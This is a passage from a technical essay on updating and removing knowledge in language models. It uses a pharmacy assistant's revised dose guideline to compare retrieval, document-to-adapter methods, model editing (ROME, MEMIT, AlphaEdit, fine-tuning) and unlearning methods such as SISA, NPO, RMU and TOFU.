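The training that beat retrieval also took far more computation than one pass through the documents. The QuALITY collection has about 1.6 million tokens, and the largest run used 700 million generated tokens, over 400 times as many. Han and colleagues put the total at 1.316 × 10²⁰ operations, three-quarters of it for generating the text. At 4.8 × 10¹³ operations per question, the pharmacy could use retrieval for 2.7 million questions, or about three and a half years, before matching that total. The training would cost perhaps $180, for 90 processor-hours at $2 an hour. The larger burden is having to train the model further and test the changed weights again whenever a guideline is revised.

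Yang and colleagues report a much larger advantage for training. On multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, Mistral 7B scored 27.6% unaided, 65.4% with retrieval, 32.0% after training on the articles and 81.3% after training on questions and answers. But the training and test questions were written from the same 200-token passages, though by different models, so some of the test answers probably appeared in training. The low score after training on the articles is also suspect, because the adapters covered only part of the attention layers, which Thinking Machines found to work poorly, and a limit of 300 tokens per training sequence would have cut off most of each 1,000-token chunk.

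Training on generated text is now a serious alternative to retrieval for a fixed collection that thousands of people will ask about for years, though ideally the model would use both. Retrieval is still better for facts that change.

### Documents turned into adapters

A newer group of methods converts a document directly into a LoRA adapter. They build on context distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question x and the document c, and the student sees only the question. Training adjusts the student to minimise:

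KL(teacher's answers given x and c, student's answers given x)

averaged over many questions about the document. If it succeeds, the student answers as though the document were in its input. Doing this separately for every document is slow, however.

Charakorn and colleagues replaced the separate training runs with a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. Their hypernetwork has 309 million parameters. It takes the frozen base model's activations on the document and outputs the two thin matrices of an adapter in less than a second. It processes a long document in pieces, produces a rank-8 adapter for each, and stacks the matrices so that the corrections add up. On SQuAD, a reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its input. In a simpler test, it could recall a four-digit number hidden in 40,000 tokens of text, although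 the base model can read only 8,000 at once. Answering from the adapter took less than 50 MB of extra memory, however long the text.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) trains a similar generator with the same teacher-and-student arrangement. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With an adapter made from an unseen document, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without the adapter. This test is easier than answering questions because it supplies the correct text up to each token. The model still got about one token in seven wrong, even though training put extra weight on hard tokens such as names and numbers. That error rate is high for a dosing table. Devine and colleagues expect that it will be most useful to load the adapter and keep the document in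 the input as well.

These adapters share features of both retrieval and fine-tuning. They change the model by adding parameters, but they are built from the same documents that retrieval would use, and the owner can replace an adapter in a moment. They lack some advantages of a document store, because a pharmacist can't read an adapter to check the dose and the assistant can't quote from it. A question about two drugs may need two documents, and *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the compressed codes of several documents before turning them into a single adapter. To delete one document after that, the owner has to rebuild the adapter from the others.

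### Missed and conflicting documents

A system that retrieves the wrong chunk will usually quote it faithfully. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several reasons why the right text may be missing: splitting a document scatters its evidence, a search for the best few chunks may miss other relevant ones, and the chunks must fit in limited space. Retrieval is more likely to fail when a question requires more facts. If the search finds each needed passage 90% of the time, independently, it finds all three passages for a question that needs three only 73% of the time. Retrieving more chunks helps up to a point, but models tend to overlook things in long inputs. Lampinen and colleagues gave their model only an eighth of the documents in their largest datasets because more text caused interference.

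Even when the search works, the retrieved text may conflict with other information. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict: between the input and what the model learned in training, between two passages in the input, and within the model's own knowledge, when the model answers the same question differently depending on the wording.

If the old guideline is still in the store, the retrieved passages will probably conflict. Both versions are about the same drug and use nearly the same words, so both will score well. *ARCagent* (2026) deals with the harder case in which current guidelines disagree, using chronic fatigue syndrome as its example. It keeps a register of known disagreements, attached to the relevant chunks, so that the software can present both positions with their sources instead of relying on the model to detect the conflict.

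Experiments differ on how often models follow supplied text that conflicts with their own knowledge, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the text. In a 2021 experiment it cites, researchers simply swapped one name for another in an existing passage, and models kept to their remembered answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, researchers supplied fluent passages arguing for the new answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. A properly written guideline is closer to the second kind of text.

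A model that follows retrieved documents will follow them even when they are wrong. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the input contained plausible but conflicting text. Retrieval can therefore make an assistant less accurate than it would be with no documents, so it is important to control who can add pages to the store.

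People want retrieval for facts that are disputed or change over time, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that these are the facts on which models are least likely to change their answers to match the context. It also reports that whether a fact is disputed or changeable predicts this resistance better than how well known the fact is.

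A model may also follow new evidence only in part. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations, with the updated evidence in the input. The researchers measured correctness and also counted answers that kept outdated content and answers that mixed the old advice with the new. A mixed answer could be especially dangerous at the pharmacy, for example if it gave the new dose size but the old number of doses per day. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model more forcefully to prioritize the new evidence, which any engineer can easily test.

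A more direct remedy is to change the model's activations. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in activation space that controls whether a model answers from the input or from memory. Adding a vector along this direction made models from four families rely more on retrieved documents. This is a little surprising, because earlier work found that individual attention heads can switch roles when the conflict between input and memory changes slightly. The vector presumably increases reliance on wrong passages too, so the method makes sense only with a well-maintained document store.

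### What deletion guarantees

Deleting a document from the store removes it exactly, provided that the owner also deletes its chunks, their embeddings, any cached text and any adapters made from it. Unlike a training run, a change to the store also can't disturb answers to unrelated questions, because the model's probabilities stay the same as long as the software inserts nothing new into the request.

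Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so a model that learned the old dose in training can still give it whenever the search fails, and any traces of the patient's record remain. The only evidence that the model uses the passages it receives is a test score.

### The new maximum dose

| Yardstick | Document store with retrieval | Document turned into an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Adds text to the input | Adds parameters beside frozen weights |
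| Goal | New or changing knowledge | The same, with less reading per question |
| Data | Documents | Documents, and a trained hypernetwork |
| Persistence | One request for each passage; until someone updates the store | Until someone replaces the file |
| Scope | None of the model's structure | An added module |
| Cost for 8 billion parameters | No training; 4.8 × 10¹³ operations per question for 3,000 tokens, plus the search | Under a second per document in *Doc-to-LoRA*, after training the hypernetwork; little per question |
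| Guarantee | Exact deletion from the store; test scores for the answers | Exact removal of a separate adapter; test scores for the answers |

Retrieval is the natural choice for the new guideline. The engineer should add it with its date and move the old version from the searchable store to an archive. Since a missed page could lead to an overdose, it would be wise not to rely on embeddings alone. The software can also check each question for drug names, including brand names and common misspellings, and always insert the current dosing entry for every drug it recognises. A 100-token entry takes very little compute to process.

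The test should use questions as pharmacists type them, including some about two drugs at once. For each question, the engineer should record whether the right entry reached the model and whether the answer matches that entry in full, including how often to take the drug, because the two failures have different remedies. Whether the model gives the new dose matters more at the counter than whether it in any sense believes it. The engineer should also withhold the entry for some questions. The assistant should then reply that it can't find the current guideline. If it gives the old maximum instead, the pharmacy has a reason to consider changing the weights.

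## The case for rewriting single facts: model editing

Suppose the search misses the new dosing entry and the assistant gives the old maximum dose from memory. Further training could correct that one number, but the engineer would need training text, the run could change every weight, and someone would have to retest answers unrelated to painkillers. With model editing, the engineer states the new fact once, and software computes the change to the weights.

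Model editing makes most sense if a model stores each fact in a place that researchers can find. Early experiments suggested that models do this, at least roughly.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

The feed-forward part of each layer has two main weight matrices. For each token, the first produces a long list of numbers, k. The second, W, turns k into an output, Wk, which the model adds to what it passes to the next layer. Editing methods treat k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. At the last token of a drug's name, the key represents the drug, and the value holds some of what the model has learned about it.

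Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for these stores in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took 1,000 statements that it could complete correctly, such as one naming the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the numbers representing the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. With the noise still in, they restored the original activation at one layer and one token. Restoring a middle layer at the last token of the name raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the feed-forward parts contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

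### The ROME update

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W in a single middle layer. Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and their values in a matrix V. Assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit, so that it minimises the sum of squared differences between WK and V. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible, but it must turn the key k into the new value v exactly. This condition adds a term with an unknown column of numbers, Λ:

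W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Write C for KKᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition W′k = v then requires Λ to be (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the update is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

For example, suppose a layer's lists each hold two numbers, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which returns every list unchanged. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then the correction v − Wk is (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

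| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), perpendicular to the target | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), overlapping with the target | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edit works and leaves the output for the perpendicular key unchanged, but it also applies the whole correction to the overlapping key. If two painkillers have similar keys, editing the stored dose of one can change the stored dose of the other.

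C reduces this damage by making the change smaller in directions where stored keys tend to be large. Suppose the target key is (1, 1) and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, because stored keys are typically much larger in the first direction. The key (1, 0) then receives only 10% of the correction and (0, 1) receives 90%. If C were the identity matrix, each would receive half. Nobody has a list of a model's stored keys, so Meng, Bau and colleagues estimate C from the keys the model produces on Wikipedia text.

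The software still has to find k and v. For k, it averages the keys from about 50 short texts that end with the subject's name. For v, it holds the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the layer's output until the model gives the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's description of the subject the same. The penalty matters because the key represents the drug rather than the question, so the drug's uses, side effects and dose may all depend on the value that the edit replaces.

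### Thousands of facts, and a protected set

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for many facts together. Let the columns of K₁ and V₁ be the new keys and values, and let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the corrections they need. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the old and new pairs together, which gives the change:

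Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000, so the old knowledge counts as much as 15,000 average keys. Unlike ROME, MEMIT balances the new fact against this old knowledge, so the target key may not produce exactly the requested output. In the toy layer, with the identity matrix for C₀, it gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as six in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, so that no single matrix changes much.

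AlphaEdit is stricter about old knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys they want to protect in a matrix K₀ and build a matrix P that removes from any change the directions those keys use. The directions left over are called the null space. Because PK₀ = 0:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The edited matrix gives exactly the same outputs as before for the protected keys, however large Δ is. This is a theorem, but it covers only one matrix and the keys in K₀.

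Suppose the engineer protects (1, 1) in the toy layer and still wants (1, 0) to give (0, 1). The only matrix that does both has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). But with this matrix (0, 1), which ROME left unchanged, gives (1, 0). The projection has moved the damage from a key in the sample to one outside it. If the engineer protects (0, 1) as well, no free direction remains, so the edit is impossible.

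Real layers have the same difficulty. AlphaEdit samples keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and each key has perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 numbers, so the sample will usually leave no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the sampled keys use it very little, meaning that the eigenvalue measuring this use is below 0.01. In a small 12-layer model, *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) had to raise the cut-off from 0.02 to 0.1 because one layer otherwise had no free directions. Because the keys still use these directions slightly, the equation holds only approximately, and, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out, small leaks accumulate over successive edits.

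### Success, generalisation and locality

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Edit success is the share of edited facts for which the model gives the new answer when asked the original question. Generalisation is the same share for rephrased questions. Locality is the share of questions about other facts that the model still answers as it did before the edit. Luo and colleagues call the questions used for the first two measures Q⁺ and those used for locality Q⁻.

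CounterFact, the test set that came with ROME, makes locality hard. Its edits are false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, and its locality questions are about similar subjects, such as another physicist's field. It counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. These are percentages:

| Model | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
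|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| The same after a ROME edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| The same after 2,000 MEMIT edits | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| The same after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit clearly beats MEMIT here, and Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same AlphaEdit scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Locality still fell by more than 20 points. The theorem allows this because the sampled keys may not include the neighbours tested in CounterFact. The same study found that AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because their layers are built differently.

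### When the model has to write the answer itself

CounterFact's criterion is lenient. An edit passes if the new dose has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, even if the model would write something else. Other common tests use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks only the next token. Suppose the answer has four tokens and the model gets each right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. It scores 80% under teacher forcing, but it would write the whole answer correctly only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Many tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so a reply that gives the new dose and then goes back to the old one would pass.

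Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids. They edited models one fact at a time to correct wrong answers, let the edited models write freely, and had another language model judge the new answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% under the usual test to 58.5%, and MEMIT's from 92.9% to 55.2%. The average over six editing methods was 38.5%, although papers commonly report about 96% for such methods.

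The lowest scores came from GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added parameters. GRACE fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then added wrong information. On Llama 3 8B, putting instructions and other context before the question also cut GRACE's success from 99.8% to 41.2%, even under teacher forcing, while ROME lost only about 5 points. The pharmacy's assistant has a system prompt before every question, so a test without one would be misleading.

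Suresh and Hariharan also found that models edited with AlphaEdit produced incoherent text even though their success scores matched the published ones. They could not tell whether the editing or a software fault was responsible.

### What should follow from a new fact

Lowering a drug's maximum dose in the model should also change the answers that depend on it. If the limit falls from 4 grams a day to 3, the assistant should allow six 500-milligram tablets a day instead of eight, and recognise that a patient who took seven has exceeded the limit. None of the editing formulas includes these consequences. They change the value stored under one key, and the other answers change only if the rest of the network uses the new value.

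An edited model can miss even the simplest consequence of a new fact. Like ordinary training, a ROME edit teaches a fact in only one direction, so Meng, Bau and colleagues need a second edit to teach the reverse. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested longer chains of consequences with a benchmark called MQuAKE. After an edit that changes the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Edited models that recalled the new facts well did very badly on such questions.

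*VLKEB* (2024) found a similar weakness in models that handle both images and text. The base models answered 36.8% of questions about content related to the edits. Models fine-tuned on the edits scored lower than that after more than ten further edits. The pharmacy has another reason for caution, because Meng, Bau and colleagues did not study numerical knowledge, such as doses.

### How many edits a model can take

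How many edits a model can take before losing general ability depends on the editing method. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), general ability dropped sharply after ten edits with MEND, which uses a second network to predict weight changes. With MEMIT and an added restraint, it stayed close to the original model's after 100 edits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods preserved Llama-2-7B's abilities for fewer than 20 edits, though a few did so for hundreds or thousands.

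ROME's record is mixed. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), its locality and retention of earlier edits fell to zero by the 25th edit on GPT-2 XL, while MEMIT showed no such collapse in the same test on GPT-J. But ROME still had about 99% success after 100 edits in a diffusion language model, which doesn't write strictly from left to right, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The side effects were still substantial, with locality dropping from 100% to about 67% by the tenth edit before recovering a little.

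Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, offer the best explanation so far of why editing methods fail after many edits. When they edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, but solving for all the facts together still worked at 10,000.

They base their explanation on how fast the weights can grow. Each sequential edit adds the product of a correction, the new key and the inverse of a matrix, M. In the simplest methods, M contains only the old knowledge and the current key, so the thousandth edit can change the weights about as much as the first, and the limit on the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. More careful methods add the keys of all earlier edits to M. M then grows roughly in proportion to t, so the limit on each new change shrinks like 1/t, and the limit on the total grows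 like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about ln t. Solving for all the facts together revises the earlier corrections instead of adding new ones to them, so the limit on the total stays constant.

Liu and colleagues derive an update that adds facts one at a time but gives the same weights as solving for all of them together. It keeps a running version of M and uses the original weights. The equivalence is exact for edits to a single layer, but not when changes in one layer alter the keys that reach the next. The limits also assume that keys and corrections stay bounded, an assumption that can fail as a model nears collapse.

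Stable weights do not guarantee accurate edits, either. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, this method had 91.3% success, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, down only slightly from 72.5% after 1,000 edits. But generalisation was 49.0% and locality 8.8%. Locality was already 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the later edits contributed little to the low score.

Edit counts from different experiments are hard to compare because some add facts one at a time and others add them in groups. Suresh and Hariharan added 100 at a time, so their 2,000 edits took only 20 updates. Their success rate on Llama 3 8B fell to about 49% at 5,000 edits, which is no better than chance on CounterFact. The rate on GPT-J fell just as far but was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, which makes the 5,000-edit figures a little suspect. The decline in Llama 3 8B's general abilities looks more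 reliable, since its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that earlier methods lost nearly all general ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method, which controls the growth of the numbers involved, avoided collapse through 20,877 edits.

### Are special editing methods needed?

Papers on editing have usually included ordinary fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (ICLR 2026) that earlier researchers had run it badly, training the model on each fact until it was memorised before moving on to the next. Normal fine-tuning goes through all the facts many times.

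The order of training makes a large difference. After fact-by-fact training on 1,000 facts in five groups, Llama 3 8B had 96% success on the last group but only 51% on the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. Going through all the facts repeatedly instead raised overall success from 75.3% to 99.7%. Averaging the gradient over several facts at each step also protected the model's general abilities.

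They then tried 160 places to train in Llama 3 8B, covering every layer and both its attention and feed-forward parts. Almost any place could take the new facts. This weakens the argument that an editor must first locate a fact, since a place where training can write a fact needn't be where the model originally stored it. Their method, LocFT-BF, usually trains one feed-forward matrix. The table shows results for 3,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering set, with Llama 3 8B writing its own answers:

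| Method | Success | Generalisation | General ability | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.3 |

LocFT-BF edited 100,000 facts in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 99.8% success and 57.6% generalisation, while general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. This shows that ten changes are not always too many. But LocFT-BF handles a new fact by adding it to the list and training on the whole list again, so the result doesn't show that a live model can take 100,000 separate changes.

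The experiments also don't test locality. They test general abilities such as arithmetic and translation, which could survive even if an edit changed the doses the model gives for related drugs. Generalisation also varied. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B, it was only 11.8%, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT, though Yang, Tang and colleagues report that adding varied text before the training questions closes such gaps.

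Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues noticed in 2022 that plain fine-tuning beat ROME at 10,000 facts, probably because it treated them all together. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) then matched specialized editing methods on large sets of facts with slightly modified fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues improved a specialized method and reached the same practical lesson, that solving for all the facts together matters more than choosing a particular formula.

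The two training orders are identical when there is only one fact to change, so the dispute remains open for single facts. In free-writing tests by Yang, Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning did slightly better than ROME on Llama-2-7b-chat (61.1% against 58.5%) but worse on Llama 3 8B (56.0% against 69.1%).

### Cost and profile

One edit takes very little computation. Finding v might take 25 steps on ten texts of 20 tokens, or 5,000 tokens in all. At 4N operations per token, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations for the pharmacy's model, about as much as answering five questions. Estimating C takes 1,000 times as many, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷, if the software samples 10 million tokens, but it can reuse the result for later edits. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT took about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits on GPT-J, which is roughly 3 seconds each.

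A ROME edit has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, since it adds the product of one column and one row to W. For one feed-forward matrix in Qwen3 8B, the column and row together contain about 16,000 numbers. The engineer can therefore keep the edit in a separate file and remove it exactly, although most editing software writes it into the weights.

| Yardstick | Computed edit (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | Fine-tuning on a list of facts (LocFT-BF) |
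|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Overwrites existing weights | The same |
| Goal | Replace or add chosen facts | The same |
| Data | Single facts, and general text for estimating C | Questions and answers, preferably with rephrasings |
| Persistence | Permanent in the weights, unless stored separately | The same |
| Scope | One matrix or a few | Usually one matrix |
| Cost | Seconds per fact, after estimating C | Under a second per fact in the published tests |
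| Guarantee | AlphaEdit: unchanged outputs for sampled keys at that matrix, if the null space is exact; otherwise test scores | Test scores, and a way back from a saved copy |

### The old dose in the weights

The pharmacy should use editing as a backup to the document store if the assistant keeps giving the old maximum when the search fails.

Fine-tuning one matrix on a short list of facts is probably the better way to correct the weights. The list should include the drug's brand names, rephrased and reversed questions, and consequences such as the number of tablets per day. It should also include the unchanged doses of similar drugs, so that the loss penalises changing them. When the next guideline arrives, the engineer should add it to the list and fine-tune again from the saved original weights, not from the edited model.

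The test should use the pharmacy's real system prompt without the retrieved entry, and let the assistant write complete answers. Pharmacists should read each answer in full, because the old dose could reappear in the last sentence. They should also check every other painkiller in the dosing table, and repeat the test after any later fine-tuning, which could bring the old dose back.

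## The case for removing data or knowledge: unlearning

The former patient who complained to the pharmacy has no replacement answer to suggest. If the assistant connects the patient's name with epilepsy, an edit could change epilepsy to asthma, but the assistant would then give out a false record instead of a true one. Some content has to be removed without a replacement. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguish editing, which starts from a chosen new answer, from unlearning, which need not replace what it removes. Unlearning is usually meant to remove private details, copyrighted text and knowledge that helps people do harm.

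### Two aims with one name

A patient may want a pharmacy record to have no influence on a model. A government wants a model that can't help anyone build a biological weapon, whichever documents it was trained on. People call both goals unlearning, but achieving one doesn't achieve the other. If a newspaper in the pre-training data also reported the patient's illness, a model retrained without the pharmacy record may still reproduce that information. Similarly, leaving a thousand papers on a virus out of training removes their influence completely, but a capable model might infer much of their content from textbooks.

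The standard for the first aim is clear: the model that training would have produced without the record. The second requires someone to decide what separates dangerous knowledge from ordinary virology. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers usually unlearn a collection of sample texts about the unwanted subject, which is harder than unlearning isolated texts because the subject is connected to others.

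*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) studied this difficulty in a model trained entirely on invented data. The model had 31 million parameters and learned six facts about each of roughly 120,000 subjects. The researchers then tried to make it forget one kind of fact altogether by training it to give the same value for every subject. This was hard to do without severely damaging the rest of the model. But they had deliberately filled the model close to capacity, which may have made the damage worse.

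### Exact, certified and approximate unlearning

The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so training on the same data can produce many different models. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore define unlearning as exact when training on all the data and then removing a record produces the same distribution of models as training without that record from the start. Retraining from scratch without the record meets this definition, but it takes as much computation as a full training run.

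Certified unlearning allows a small difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, write A for the training procedure, D for the data, x for the record and M for the removal procedure. For every set T of possible models, they require:

P(M(A(D), D, x) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without x) is in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the owner removed the record or never had it can become at most 52.5% sure of either by inspecting the weights. δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails. When both ε and δ are zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

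Even if the new weights are close to those of a retrained model, they can still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each record has its own weight, which stays at zero unless the record was in the training data. If unlearning only shrinks that weight to 0.001, the nonzero value still shows that the record was used.

Their removal method takes a single step:

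new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the gradient of the loss on the removed record, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. For example, a model with one weight, trained by squared error on the numbers 2, 4 and 6, learns their average, 4. For removing the 6, Δ = 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 and H = 2 + 2 = 4. The new weight is 4 + Δ/H = 4 − 1 = 3, which is exactly the average of 2 and 4. With other losses the step leaves a small error, which Guo and colleagues hide by adding a random term to the loss during the original training.

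The proof assumes a linear model and a convex loss, which means that any minimum training reaches is the lowest one. Language models satisfy neither assumption, and for 8 billion parameters H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Guo and colleagues also note that differentially private training meets their definition without a removal step, because it limits the influence of every record from the start. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach because a small influence isn't zero, which is a reasonable objection when a patient wants the record gone.

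In approximate unlearning, the owner changes the weights and then tests whether the model behaves as if it had never seen the data, but has no formal proof that it does. Nearly all unlearning of large language models is approximate.

### Retraining a twentieth of the system

Bourtoule and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning. In SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, the owner divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models share nothing during training, and the system combines their predictions by voting or averaging. With 20 equal shards, each record influences only one of the 20 models, so deleting a record requires retraining at most 5% of the system.

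Slicing reduces the work further. The owner divides each shard into, say, 50 slices, trains on the first, then on the first two, and so on, saving the weights before adding each slice. If the record is in the last slice, the owner repeats only the last step, which is about 4% of the shard's training. For a record in a random slice, the owner repeats about two-thirds of the training on average, because the later steps cover more data.

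With 20 shards and 50 slices, handling eight deletions from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The speedup was limited partly because eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, though starting from a pre-trained model greatly reduced this drop.

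According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exactness also holds only if the deletion requests don't depend on the trained models. A patient who asks for deletion because the assistant quoted the record breaks this condition, since the request then carries information about the old model. The paper restores a guarantee for such cases by using shards drawn independently of one another.

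SISA is poorly suited to large language models. Twenty models of 8 billion parameters would need 320 GB of memory and 20 times as much computation for every answer. A thousand saved checkpoints would fill 16 TB. Each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and a paragraph copied across many websites would appear in many shards. SISA also cannot work on a model already trained in the ordinary way.

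Qiu and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers start with a general base model and apply SISA only to added parameters, such as adapters. Twenty rank-16 adapters for the pharmacy's model would take up less than 2 GB. The guarantee then covers the fine-tuning data but not what the base model had already learned.

### Four losses for forgetting

Most approximate methods train the model on the unwanted material with a loss designed to make the model forget it. In the table, π is the model's current probability of an unwanted answer and π₀ is that probability before unlearning.

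| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | ln π |
| Gradient difference | ln π, plus the ordinary loss on material to keep |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | (2/β) × ln(1 + (π/π₀)^β) |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Squared distance from the activations on unwanted text to a random vector, plus α × squared distance between new and old activations on other text |

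Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse, and the log-probability it lowers has no minimum. Lowering an answer's probability from 1% to one in a million takes ln π from −4.6 to −13.8, and it can keep falling. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that weights and gradients in the feed-forward layers can grow uncontrollably as a result. Gradient difference adds a term that encourages the model to keep its other abilities, but the forgetting term still has no lower limit. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), both methods quickly made the model less useful when it had to forget more than a little.

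NPO, from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), is DPO with only the rejected answer. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, which slows training. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.24 when the answer is e²⁰ (about 500 million) times less likely than before, and to 0.01 when it is e⁵⁰ times less likely. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that NPO still reduced the model's utility by 17% on average.

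RMU steers the network's activations on unwanted text towards a fixed random vector, which leaves later layers little usable information. The second term of its loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Qiu and colleagues note that RMU updates only three layers. It is better suited to removing a subject than removing a record. A model that had never read any virology wouldn't respond to it with one particular random vector, so RMU doesn't aim to match a model retrained without the unwanted text.

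### TOFU, and editing as a way to forget

*TOFU* (2024) is the most widely used test of record removal. It uses 200 fictional authors generated by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, apply an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

The comparison uses the truth ratio, which measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer relative to wrong ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the truth ratios of the two models on the forgotten authors. Its p-value, called forget quality, is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as success. Model utility combines nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts.

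Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used TOFU to test whether editing methods can unlearn. They tried to make Llama-2-7B forget 10% of the authors with ROME, WISE and IKE, which puts examples of the new answers in the prompt. An edit needs a new answer, so they tested three kinds: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an evasive answer to the effect that the model knows nothing. The table shows each editor's result with the highest forget quality. Overlap is ROUGE, which measures how much wording the model's answers share with the correct answers about the authors to be forgotten.

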